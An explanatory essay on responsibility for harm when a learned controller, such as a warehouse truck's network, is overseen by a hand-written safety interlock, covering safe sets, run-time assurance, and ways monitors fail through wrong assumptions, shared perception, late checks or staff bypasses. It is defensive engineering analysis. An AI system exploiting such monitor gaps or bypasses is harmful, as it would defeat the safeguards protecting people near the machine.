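# Who is responsible when a learned controller overseen by hand-written safety rules causes harm?

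## How do hand-written rules oversee a learned controller, and what does "responsible" mean?

Cars, aircraft, mobile robots and factory vehicles increasingly take their speed and steering commands from a learned controller, a component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Because nobody writes down what the network should do in each situation, engineers who want its performance in a machine that can injure people often add a second component, written by hand. This component blocks, alters or replaces any command that would break a safety constraint, which is a condition the machine must always satisfy, such as a minimum distance from people. Control engineers call the component a monitor, a shield, a safety filter or run-time assurance. An older industrial word is interlock.

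When such a machine hurts someone, more parties could be to blame than with an ordinary vehicle. One team trained the network, another wrote the rule, one company put both into a product, and another ran it. Responsibility is hard to assign partly because the facts are complicated, and partly because "responsible" has several meanings that people switch between without noticing.

### From proposed command to moving machine

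Suppose a driverless truck carries pallets around a warehouse. A trained network chooses its speed and route, and an interlock brakes the truck when a detected person is too close.

The same sequence runs many times a second. The network takes in sensor data and outputs a command, such as "continue at two metres per second". The interlock then checks the command against the truck's speed and the distance to the nearest detected person. If the command passes, it reaches the motors unchanged; otherwise, the interlock substitutes the fallback, which for this truck is full braking. Once the person has walked away, the network's commands get through again.

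Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, write this as a function that takes the machine's state, *x*, and the controller's command, *u*<sub>des</sub>, and returns the command the machine receives, *u*<sub>act</sub>. The function's first priority is to keep the machine within its constraints, and its second is to keep *u*<sub>act</sub> as close to *u*<sub>des</sub> as those constraints allow. Designs vary in how closely they keep to the controller's command. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, distinguish switching, which hands the whole machine to a simple backup controller, from shielding, which rejects or modifies a single command and leaves the learned controller in charge. The truck's interlock uses switching, whereas a shield might reduce a commanded speed of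 two metres per second to one.

A rule against getting "too close" needs a numerical threshold, and setting it takes a little physics. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit anything but can no longer brake in time. They therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the constraint now from the safe set, the states from which the machine can keep satisfying it. An interlock has to act before the machine leaves the safe set, which is earlier than an onlooker would see danger.

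Suppose the truck must stay half a metre from anyone, its brakes take half a second to bite, and they then take two metres per second off its speed every second. For a person standing still, the braking threshold in metres at speed *v* is

0.5 + 0.5*v* + *v*²/4

The threshold is the sum of the margin, the distance the truck rolls before the brakes take effect, and the braking distance. It is 2.5 metres at two metres per second and 4.25 metres at three. Each time a person comes within the threshold, the interlock must act to prevent harm. Safety engineers call such an occasion a demand.

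Zheng and colleagues describe this arrangement as separating capability from authority. The network provides the skill, but its commands reach the wheels only while the conditions for trusting them are met.

### Why engineers divide the work

An inspector cannot point to a line of code in a neural network that makes it keep its distance from people. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, and testers can only sample the situations it will meet. The truck's rule, by contrast, fits on one line, so an engineer can check the arithmetic, measure the brakes and work out the result at every speed the truck can reach. *Certified Control* (2021) calls this kind of safety controller a "small trusted base". It is simpler than the main controller and can veto it, so the safety argument can rest on it even if nobody can verify the rest.

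Using an interlock also saves engineers work. Hobbs and colleagues observe that checking the interlock gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check when the controller changes. They can update the truck's network every month and leave the braking rule as it was.

The check also works the same way whatever controller it oversees, even a person. In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues classify that system as an interlock, with a human in place of the network.

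In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) assume that neural networks are untrustworthy by definition. They tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover with a camera and a laser range sensor. The network ran under Linux, while the interlock and the fallback ran in a separate, protected part of the same chip so that they would keep working if the network's output came late or its side of the chip came under cyberattack. Like the truck's interlock, the rover's enforced an envelope, which can limit speed and distance from obstacles. In both machines, the fallback prevented faults caused by the network.

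All of this reasoning depends on the rule's assumptions about the machine, such as the strength of the truck's brakes. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the real machine differs too much from the engineers' model of it. They present the interlock as an addition to some confidence in the controller, not a substitute for it.

### The arrangement in today's cars

The Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car, runs on software that its developer, the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes as two systems working in parallel. An "end-to-end" model, a learned system that goes from sensor data to driving decisions, does the core driving. A "classical safety stack" runs beside it and adds redundancy and guardrails. In another post, on the car's 2025 safety award from the European testing body Euro NCAP, NVIDIA extends that redundancy to sensing, planning and execution, so the second system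 does more than veto the model's decisions. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes a similar pairing of the company's newer Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks. The CLA's system is "level 2" driver assistance, so a human driver must still supervise both the model and the safety stack.

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver in the car to take over. In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described a separate onboard validation layer that verifies the trajectories the company's generative model produces. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* added that the layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

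That looks like an interlock, but Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and says that it draws on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The limits may be hand-written while part of the machinery that applies them is learned. The layer is also not fully separate from the controller, since by Waymo's December account the same foundation model that generates trajectories also generates signals for validating them. The argument for a rule that someone can read and check therefore applies to only part of Waymo's layer, and outsiders cannot tell how large a part.

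Waymo has a commercial stake in presenting the layer as essential. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told the news site Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. Axios' article, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, points out that the standards Waymo urges on the industry favour Waymo itself, which has the longest head start.

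The warehouse truck also mixes hand-written and learned parts, though to a lesser degree. Its braking rule is one hand-written line, but the rule depends on a trained network to detect people.

### The people behind the truck

Seven parties have a hand in the truck, and each has work to do long before an accident.

| Party | Its work |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the network that chooses speed and route |
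| Interlock engineer | Writes the braking rule and states what it assumes about the truck |
| Integrator | Combines network, interlock and vehicle into one product and writes the manual |
| Operating organisation | The warehouse company: runs the trucks, maintains them and trains staff |
| Human overseer | An employee who watches twelve trucks on a screen and has a stop button |
| Standards body | Publishes technical requirements for driverless trucks |
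| Regulator | Inspects workplaces and enforces safety law |

In real cases, one firm may fill several of these roles, and a single row may stand for dozens of people. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for mapping such roles, lists among the contributors to a learned system the organisations that gather its training data and the suppliers of its open-source tools and cloud services. Political theorists call this the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it becomes difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for it.

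Suppose the manual requires a weekly brake test, but for two months the warehouse company's mechanic has signed the sheet without doing it. The brakes are worn and now slow the truck at half the rate the braking rule is based on. A worker is standing in an aisle as the truck approaches at two metres per second. The interlock triggers full braking at 2.5 metres, as its engineer intended. A second and a half later the truck, still moving at one metre per second, hits the worker and breaks their ankle.

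### What "responsible" can mean

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate four senses of responsibility: role, causal, legal and moral. They adapt these from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who illustrated his senses with the story of a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer discusses in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain had role responsibility for the passengers' safety because it was part of the job. The captain was causally responsible for the loss of the ship by drinking every night, though the captain always blamed the winter storms. The courts found the captain legally responsible in criminal and civil proceedings, and the captain is morally responsible for the deaths. Hart also included a sense for mental capacity, which the captain had because the doctors thought the captain sane. Porter and colleagues assume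 that adults have this capacity, and they treat moral responsibility as a separate sense, where Hart had grouped it with legal liability.

Role responsibility consists of the duties that attach to a position before anything goes wrong, such as the mechanic's weekly test. Porter and colleagues accept that a machine can have tasks, and choosing the truck's speed is the network's task. They deny that it can have duties, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act differently. They also propose that a well-assigned role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The human overseer's role is not achievable, because someone with twelve trucks on a screen cannot notice one of them braking badly and stop it within a second and a half. The stop button also relies on the same worn brakes.

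Causal responsibility is wider and implies no criticism. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Worn brakes, a speed of two metres per second, a threshold of 2.5 metres and a worker in the aisle together produce the collision, and removing any one of them prevents it. Even with worn brakes, the truck would have stopped a quarter of a metre short of the worker at one metre per second, or half a metre short with a threshold of 3.5 metres. So the network's choice of speed, the engineer's choice of threshold and the worker's presence are all causes, and the test does not rank them.

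Liability means that the law requires someone to pay compensation, obey an order or face punishment. In the common-law tort of negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. The mechanic's false signatures fit these requirements well. The worker will probably still sue the warehouse company, because employers can be vicariously liable for their employees' wrongs. Porter and colleagues list causal responsibility among the necessary conditions of liability. Ryan and colleagues, largely the same group, add that a party can be vicariously responsible without contributing causally at all. The two statements are consistent if the employee's wrong has to cause the harm but the employer's own conduct does not.

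Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise. Porter and colleagues define it in two steps. An outcome is attributable to a person who helped cause it, could have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it. The person deserves blame only if they also failed to meet a moral duty or a general standard of care. The mechanic meets every condition. If the company's managers had no reason to doubt the signatures, they may deserve no blame for the injury, even though their company has to pay for it.

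The interlock engineer's responsibility is harder to judge. Any engineer could foresee that brakes wear, and a longer threshold was available, so the injury is plausibly attributable to the engineer. Blame depends on the standard of care, which means deciding whether it was enough to state the brake assumption and require a weekly test, or whether a careful engineer would have had the truck measure its own braking. People who agree on every fact of the accident could still disagree about that.

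The overseer's only role was to watch. Porter and colleagues reach a similar verdict in their own hypothetical case of a collision at sea, where the remote operator of a crewless ship loses the radio link before being able to change course. The failure to steer is not morally attributable to the operator, but a failure to raise the alarm might be, if that was still possible.

Accountability differs from all four because it is a relationship between two parties. Bovens defined it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) for the study of European government. In his definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, because without it the actor is merely supplying information.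 Publishing the truck's data logs would be transparency but not accountability, since no particular forum would have to examine them.

A party can be accountable without being at fault. After the accident, the regulator can require the integrator to explain why the truck could not sense weak brakes, and can order a change, even if the integrator broke no rule and deserves no blame. Conversely, a standards body whose requirements overlooked brake wear might deserve some criticism even though no forum can require it to explain itself.

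Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same definition to AI systems and finds that too many fail it, because people cannot question them, discuss their conduct with them or sanction them. The truck's network fails on each count. An inspector can read in the log what speed it chose but cannot ask it for a justification, and a fine would have no effect on it. Any explanation has to come from the people who trained the network, fitted it to the truck or put it into use.

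## How can harm occur when a safety interlock is in place?

Harm can occur when an interlock's assumptions about the machine or its surroundings are false, because its guarantee depends on them. An interlock that enforces the rule that the truck must never hit anyone should prevent the learned controller alone from breaking that rule, whatever commands it outputs. But the truck with the worn brakes broke a worker's ankle while its interlock worked exactly as its engineer intended.

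### Proposed and realised violations

A network that commands the truck to drive into somebody has proposed a violation, which is realised only if the truck hits them. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) build this distinction into their definition of a shield in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*. They count an intervention whenever the shield's command differs from the one the controller proposed.

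A controller can propose unsafe actions without ever committing a violation. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) had neural networks steer 15 simulated F-16s across the same circle at once. Two aircraft collided when the networks controlled them directly. When a separate component checked the networks' commands first, the aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart, even though the networks still occasionally produced an unsafe command.

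Proposed violations in the truck's log are evidence about the network, and their frequency matters because no interlock works every time. If a violation is realised, that is evidence that something the interlock relied on was false.

### The safe set and the switching rule

To act in time, an interlock checks each command against the safe set, the states from which the fallback can still protect the machine. Take a version of the warehouse truck whose constraint is simply not to touch anyone, and whose brakes bite after 0.3 seconds instead of half a second. As before, they then take two metres per second off its speed every second. The distance in metres that it needs to stop from speed *v* is

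0.3*v* + *v*²/4

At two metres per second, the truck rolls 0.6 metres before the brakes engage and another metre while braking, so its stopping distance is 1.6 metres. For a person standing still, the safe set is every combination of speed and distance in which the person is at least the stopping distance for that speed away from the truck.

Hobbs and colleagues write the switching rule as a short algorithm. The interlock predicts the state the machine would reach if it carried out the proposed command for one step. If that state is in the safe set, the command passes. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. Suppose the truck's interlock runs ten times a second. At two metres per second, the truck covers 0.2 metres between checks, so the predicted state falls outside the safe set, and the fallback takes over, when the person is less than 1.8 metres away.

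This works for as long as the truck runs, because each command that passes leads to another state in the safe set, and the fallback can, by definition, protect the machine starting from any state in that set. If a machine is too complicated for a formula, the interlock can instead simulate the fallback at every step and check that it ends somewhere safe. Hobbs and colleagues warn that these simulations become more sensitive to errors the further ahead they run.

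Switching abruptly to full braking wears out parts and would be unpleasant for a passenger. Other filters make the smallest correction that keeps the machine safe. At every step they search the safe commands for the one closest to what the controller proposed. They also limit how quickly the machine may approach the edge of the safe set. If *h* is the distance the truck has in hand beyond what it needs to stop, the filter requires

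rate of change of *h* ≥ −α(*h*)

where α is a function that the engineers choose and that falls to zero when *h* does. With α(*h*) = 2*h*, a truck with one metre in hand may use it up at two metres per second, but a truck with a quarter of a metre in hand may use it up at only half a metre per second. The truck slows down gradually as it approaches the person.

A correcting filter gives a smoother ride than a switch but requires more computing. Its search sometimes finds no acceptable command, so Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a fallback. Corsi and colleagues, whose shield also picks the nearest safe command, note that this choice may not be best in the long run. A correcting filter depends on the same facts about brakes, floors and sensors as a switch.

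### What the guarantee assumes

Mehmood and colleagues proved that a machine with their design stays within its constraints whatever the learned controller outputs. The checking component always holds a complete plan that it has already checked, such as a series of commands ending in a standstill, and replaces it only with another that passes the same check. Every command the machine carries out therefore comes from a safe plan. The theorem requires that the checking component is correct and that the machine starts with a safe plan.

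By the theorem, the machine can hit someone only if at least one of the conditions is false. Good behavior by the network is not one of those conditions, so the network's bad output cannot be the whole explanation for a collision. It may still be a cause, because a slower truck might have stopped in time.

Other work breaks "correct" down into specific conditions. Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, reduce the proof to three obligations: the machine must start safely, the monitor must detect trouble while the fallback can still handle it, and the fallback must keep the machine safe from then on. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, add that the safety software must be operating within its stated limits. Their proof assumes this condition, which covers all the facts about floors, brakes and sensors.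 Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, also assume that no other component can bypass the safety mechanism.

For the truck, this comes to seven assumptions. The table supposes that the model developer also trained the network that detects people.

| Assumption | How it can be false | Who is in a position to know |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers the hazard | A pallet slides off and hits someone the truck was never going to touch | Integrator; operating organisation, which chooses the loads |
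| Sensing is accurate | The detector misses a crouching worker | Model developer, from test results; integrator, which chose the sensors |
| The model of motion is right | The floor is wet and the brakes have half their usual effect | Interlock engineer, who knows the figure in the rule; operating organisation, which knows the floor |
| The check is fast enough | Another program on the same computer delays it | Integrator |
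| The fallback is itself safe | Hard braking tips a tall load forward | Interlock engineer and integrator, through tests with full loads |
| Nobody has bypassed the interlock | Staff leave the truck in maintenance mode | Operating organisation |
| The machine starts in the safe set | Someone is standing against the truck when it sets off | Operating organisation and its staff on the floor |

Being in a position to know affects whether a party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, which moral responsibility requires, but it is not enough to make that party blameworthy. Two rows of the table name parties who each have half of the information needed to foresee the harm. The interlock engineer knows that the rule depends on braking at two metres per second every second, but may never visit the warehouse, where cleaners mop the aisles on Fridays. The warehouse company knows about the mopping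 but may never see the rule. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety methods for systems that plan with learned models of the world, recommends that developers report the safe set, the maximum delay and the sensors on which a safety filter depends. The warehouse company could then at least compare the engineer's assumptions with the conditions on its own floor.

The table leaves out programming errors in the interlock. These happen, but aviation's record suggests that false assumptions are the larger danger. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that software met its safety requirements. Investigators have traced the failures to wrong or incomplete requirements. But aircraft makers achieve this record through slow and expensive checking, and a truck manufacturer that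 checks its code less thoroughly cannot expect to match it.

### The wet floor

Suppose a worker is standing still in an aisle that a cleaner has just mopped. On the wet floor, the brakes slow the truck by only one metre per second every second. At two metres per second, the truck now travels 0.6 metres before the brakes engage and another two metres while braking, so it needs 2.6 metres to stop.

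The interlock triggers at 1.8 metres. The truck rolls 0.6 metres, which leaves 1.2 metres for braking, and its speed when it reaches the worker is

√(2² − 2 × 1 × 1.2) = √1.6 ≈ 1.3 metres per second

Every component met its specification. The detector reported the worker's distance correctly, the interlock triggered at the distance its formula gave, and the brakes clamped the wheels with full force. The mechanic, unlike the one in the worn-brake accident, had carried out every test. But on that floor a correct rule would have triggered at 2.8 metres, so for half a second, about five checks in a row, the interlock passed a command it should have blocked.

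Tsai and colleagues argue that a robot can lose its protection even when each component behaves as designed. They list lower floor friction than expected among the conditions that a household robot should handle, by compensating or stopping. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), on robots that update their own software, similarly argues that the guarantee does not cover abrupt changes beyond the assumed limits, so a monitor has to track the physical assumptions as well as the task.

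Engineers can account for differences in the floor in several ways. Hobbs and colleagues describe rules that hold across a range of conditions rather than for a single expected value. If the engineer always assumed the worst floor, the interlock would trigger at 2.8 metres, and on a dry floor the truck would stop 1.2 metres short of people who were never in danger. In a busy aisle it might hardly move. The truck could also measure its own braking and adjust the formula, but this would not help the first time it braked on a freshly mopped aisle. The integrator could use the manual to forbid driving on wet floors, which is easy but relies on the warehouse company to keep trucks off them.

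The model of motion also has to include how people move. The truck takes 1.3 seconds to stop on a dry floor, and someone walking towards it at one metre per second covers 1.3 metres in that time, so the truck would need 2.9 metres even with perfect brakes. A rule worked out for people standing still relies on the unstated assumption that nobody walks towards the truck.

### Hazards that the rule leaves out

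An interlock can enforce its rule perfectly and still allow harm that the rule does not cover. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider a self-driving car whose interlock is automatic emergency braking. The braking guards against forward collisions, which are only some of the hazards. They cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

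Bloomfield and Rushby also give the opposing view. Accidents may begin in many ways, but in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve, so a simple interlock might not need to detect how the danger arose. This is a reasonable defence of the truck's rule for collisions, but not for falling loads, because braking could make a load more likely to fall.

Rules about distance can also fail to account for how objects affect one another. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot asked to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of a table. A rule that keeps the robot's arm clear of the pitcher would allow the movement, and the cord would pull the pitcher to the floor.

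Some experimental evidence suggests that choosing the right rule is harder than enforcing it. Tsai and colleagues cite 30 trials of CORE, a system that works out safety boundaries from camera images, on a four-legged robot. The remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or misplacing the boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct one. Thirty trials is a small sample, but the pattern matches the one in aviation.

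### When controller and interlock share one perception system

Suppose a truck's learned controller and its interlock use the same trained network to detect people, and the network misses a worker in dark clothes crouching beside a dark pallet. The controller maintains the truck's speed because the aisle appears empty. The interlock has no distance to a person to compare with its threshold, so it passes every command. The truck hits the worker, and the log contains no proposed violation.

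Engineers call this a common-cause failure because one fault disables both the component that makes the mistake and the one that should correct it. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that safety checks do no good when they are run against a faulty model of the world. Even a proof that the truck's interlock applies its formula without error would not protect the crouching worker.

Adding a second learned detector, trained on different data, may reduce the risk less than expected. If each detector misses one person in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both will miss the same person only once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this multiplication naive. Some scenes are hard for any detector, and nobody can feasibly test whether the failures are independent. If just one in a hundred of the first detector's misses also defeats the second, the truck will overlook one person in a million,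 a hundred times more than if the misses were independent.

They also doubt that giving the interlock its own learned perception helps much by itself, since the interlock could be the one that perceives the world wrongly. Combining the outputs of several detectors provides what they call weak assurance. For strong assurance, they rely on a backup that perceives the world without machine learning, and accept that its interventions will be crude. A learned safety layer that acts before this backup can still be useful, because it can react earlier and more gently, making emergency stops rarer.

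Bansal and colleagues describe a detector that could serve in a backup of this kind. It uses a conventional algorithm with known geometry to process readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It is certain to detect any obstacle at distance *x* whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If *k* were 0.05 and *b* were 0.1 metres, the truck would be certain to detect anything at least 19 centimetres tall at a distance of 1.8 metres. That includes a crouching worker, but perhaps not the outstretched leg of someone lying down. The algorithm detects only that something is there, so the truck would brake for an empty box as it would for a person.

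According to Bansal and colleagues, safety standards prohibit safety layers from using unverifiable machine-learned information, because faults could spread between layers. Their design relaxes this rule under stated conditions. For example, the safety layer may use a learned lane detector if that detector and the learned obstacle detector do not depend on each other's outputs. But the two may still use the same sensor, so a dirty lens could cause errors in both.

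Some newer filters depend even more on learning because they check safety within a learned summary of the sensor data instead of using distances and speeds. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) points out that such a summary loses information, so two different physical situations can look identical in it. If a crouching worker and a sack of grain have the same summary, the filter cannot tell them apart, even with a larger safety margin. Waymo's validation layer raises a similar question because it shares a foundation model with the controller it checks.

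The integrator is usually best placed to know that components share a detector, because it decides which data each component receives. The model developer knows how often the detector misses people in tests, but may not know that the interlock relies on that detector alone.

### Late checks and unsafe fallbacks

An interlock that checks ten times a second has no effect between checks. When Slagel and colleagues tried to prove that a vehicle would always stop before a wall, they found that the proof required a limit on the time between checks. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues applied the proof method to drones. In one example, a drone moves sideways to avoid an oncoming aircraft. The distance at which it must start includes the distance the two together cover between checks. If both fly at 20 metres per second and the drone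 checks twice a second, that distance is 20 metres.

The truck's trigger distance allows for 0.1 seconds between checks. Suppose the floor is dry and another program delays one check by a further 0.1 seconds. A truck that passed its last check just over 1.8 metres from the worker will be 1.4 metres away at the next one, and it will hit them at about 0.9 metres per second. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that control machines, breaks the delay down into sensing, preparing the data, computing, waiting in queues, communicating and moving the actuators. It recommends limiting the probability that the total delay exceeds the physical deadline, because rare delays can dominate the risk even when the interlock is fast on average.

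With good design, a late check can lead to an unnecessary stop rather than harm. In Mehmood and colleagues' system, if a check runs out of time, the machine follows the last plan that passed. The truck's equivalent would be to brake whenever a check is overdue.

Emergency braking helps only if braking is safe. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a study of learned cruise control, found that the emergency fallback could itself violate the safety constraint. Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers of the F-16's ground-collision system ranked "do no harm" above preventing collisions because of this kind of danger. The system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed, since a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.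 In those situations the pilot flies without the system's protection.

### Bypasses and blind corners

Pilots can also switch the F-16 system off, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this option made them trust it more. One pilot said in a study during its development that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The engineers therefore had test pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable, and used the results to decide how late the system should act. The system is considered nuisance-free if it acts when less than 1.5 seconds remain.

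The same pressure exists in a warehouse. A truck whose interlock triggers at 2.8 metres is safer on wet floors, but it stops more often for no visible reason, and staff with pallets to move may bypass the interlock by leaving the truck in maintenance mode. The warehouse company is best placed to discover the bypass, but the interlock engineer can foresee it if tests show how often the truck stops unnecessarily. Tsai and colleagues leave bypasses to a separate security analysis, an approach better suited to deliberate attacks than to a tired shift manager trying to keep work moving.

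Finally, a truck can be outside the safe set before the interlock has anything to react to. If a worker steps out from behind a rack 1.2 metres ahead of a truck moving at two metres per second, the truck cannot stop in time, because it needs 1.6 metres even if the interlock reacts at once. The calculation put the truck in the safe set only because it treated the hidden space behind the rack as empty.

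Corsi and colleagues faced this problem with a robot that could detect obstacles only at close range. Their shield treats any space the robot has not yet observed as unsafe, so the robot stays inside the area it can see. It never hit an obstacle in their experiments, which used only stationary obstacles. If the truck can see only 1.2 metres to the end of a rack, the same rule would limit it to about 1.5 metres per second there. The integrator knows how far the sensors reach, but only the warehouse company knows where it has put the racks.

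## Does the interlock free the learned controller's developer from responsibility for safety?

An interlock's guarantee holds even if the learned controller behaves badly, so the developer of the truck's network might reasonably leave safety to other people and concentrate on making the truck move pallets quickly.

The interlock frees the developer from having to prove the network safe, but not from all responsibility for safety. The developer influences how often the interlock has to act, and an interlock that occasionally fails will let through more harm if it has to act more often. Many engineers nevertheless reason that the interlock frees the developer from this responsibility, and an aviation standard rests on the same idea.

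### The case for an untrusted controller

The idea is older than today's neural networks. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to a 1998 paper on the Simplex architecture, which Nesti and colleagues later tested on a rover. Lui Sha, a computer scientist who applied Simplex to aircraft in 2001, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity".

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses two programs that sort a list to explain how simple, verified software can guard a complex program. One program is slow, but engineers have proved it correct. The other is fast but too complicated to verify. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the system uses the slow program instead.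 The output is therefore correct no matter who wrote the fast program, and Sha points out that even a person could do the sorting. The fast program's developer can affect only the speed, which is desirable, and not the correctness of the order, which is critical.

Sha's medical example is a hospital pump with a button that lets patients give themselves a potentially lethal painkiller. Nobody can verify how a patient will behave, so the pump has to be safe however the patient uses the button. It would be odd to hold a patient in severe pain partly responsible for the dose.

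ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) applies this reasoning to aircraft, mainly drones. Aviation authorities normally want evidence of how a manufacturer designed and tested each piece of software. The standard allows an interlock instead when a manufacturer cannot provide this evidence for a "complex function". The manufacturer may then use car parts, or components whose source code is unavailable.

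Nagarajan and colleagues, describing a draft of the standard's second edition, define a complex function as one performed by "an untrusted, less trusted or unassured system". If a complex function such as an autopilot would have needed the highest level of assurance, the monitor, the switch and the fallback must reach that level instead. The manufacturer may only let the autopilot fly in conditions where the monitor can detect its misbehaviour and the fallback can keep the aircraft safe. The published standard has separate sections of requirements for the monitor, the switch and the fallback, but none for the complex function.

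McDermid and colleagues divide the work similarly in a white paper on guardrails, which the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York had announced by mid-January 2025. They place the burden of assurance on the guardrail and treat frequent triggering as an operational or commercial matter, not a safety one. On this view, a truck that stops forty times a day does not hurt anyone, though it moves fewer pallets and annoys the customer.

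There is a good argument for giving an untrusted part no safety duty. Porter and colleagues hold that a well-assigned role should be achievable. No developer can show that a large network will never drive a truck at a person. If the developer promised this, the interlock engineer might trust the promise and choose a shorter braking threshold. An engineer who does not rely on the network for safety has to plan for its worst commands. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) describes the learned part's role as "not to guarantee safety, but to maximize performance within the safe set".

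The University of York has also published the opposite view. Its *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021) cautions that nobody can assure a system's safety without establishing justified confidence in its machine-learned part. This clearly applies to a detector that the interlock relies on. Whether it also applies to the network that chooses the speed depends on how reliable the interlock is.

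### Two demands a day, or forty

Sha's checker never misses a badly sorted list, because reading through a list settles whether it is in order. With a checker like that, the number of bad outputs makes no difference to safety, and McDermid and colleagues are right. The truck's interlock depends on a detector, a floor and a set of brakes, so it will sometimes miss. The number of misses to expect is then

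misses per day = demands per day × chance of missing a demand

Suppose a truck's network makes two demands a day on the interlock, and the interlock misses one in 10,000. The warehouse company should expect one miss in 5,000 days, or about 14 years. The developer then retrains the network to move pallets faster, and the new version drives up to people until the interlock stops it. Demands rise to 40 a day, and the expected time to a miss falls to 250 days. Nobody has changed the interlock, and its test certificate is still accurate, but the chance of at least one miss in a year has risen from about 7% to 77%. With twelve trucks, the company should expect a miss every three weeks instead of every 14 months. Some of those misses will injure nobody, because people step aside.

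The interlock's engineers could protect the company from this by designing for the worst possible network. If each truck passes 1,000 people a day and might drive at every one of them, the interlock can miss no more than one demand in five million to keep to one miss in 14 years. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 15 million demands without a miss, compared with 30,000 for the original figure. Freeing the developer from safety duties would therefore require the interlock team to do 500 times as much testing.

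IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, rates a safety function differently depending on how often it has to act. If that is no more than once a year, the standard classes its use as low-demand and rates it by its average probability of failing when needed. Any more frequent use is high-demand and is rated by dangerous failures per hour.

An interlock that misses one demand in 10,000 would meet the second-highest of the standard's four levels in low-demand use. But even two demands a day put the truck's interlock in high-demand use. If every miss counts as a dangerous failure, two demands a day would produce about eight dangerous failures per million hours, which meets only the lowest level. Forty demands a day would produce about 170, which is too many for any level.

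Multiplying the number of demands by a fixed chance of a miss works for failures that can happen afresh on each demand, such as overlooking a person. It does not work for a brake valve that seizes without any test finding it, because the next demand will go wrong whether it comes in twelve hours or in thirty-six minutes. Accidents of this kind happen about as often as valves seize, however many demands the network makes.

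### When the chance of a miss changes too

The calculation also assumes that the chance of a miss doesn't depend on how many demands the network makes or what kind they are. Frequent braking can undermine this assumption. Between weekly brake tests, a truck with two demands a day makes 14 emergency stops, and a truck with 40 makes 280. More stops wear the brakes faster, and worn brakes led to the worker's broken ankle. Staff are also more likely to bypass an interlock that keeps stopping the truck. Nagarajan and colleagues write that designers must avoid frequent switching between the complex function and the fallback, and give safe operation as a reason. The frequent stops that McDermid and colleagues describe as a commercial nuisance can therefore also become a safety hazard.

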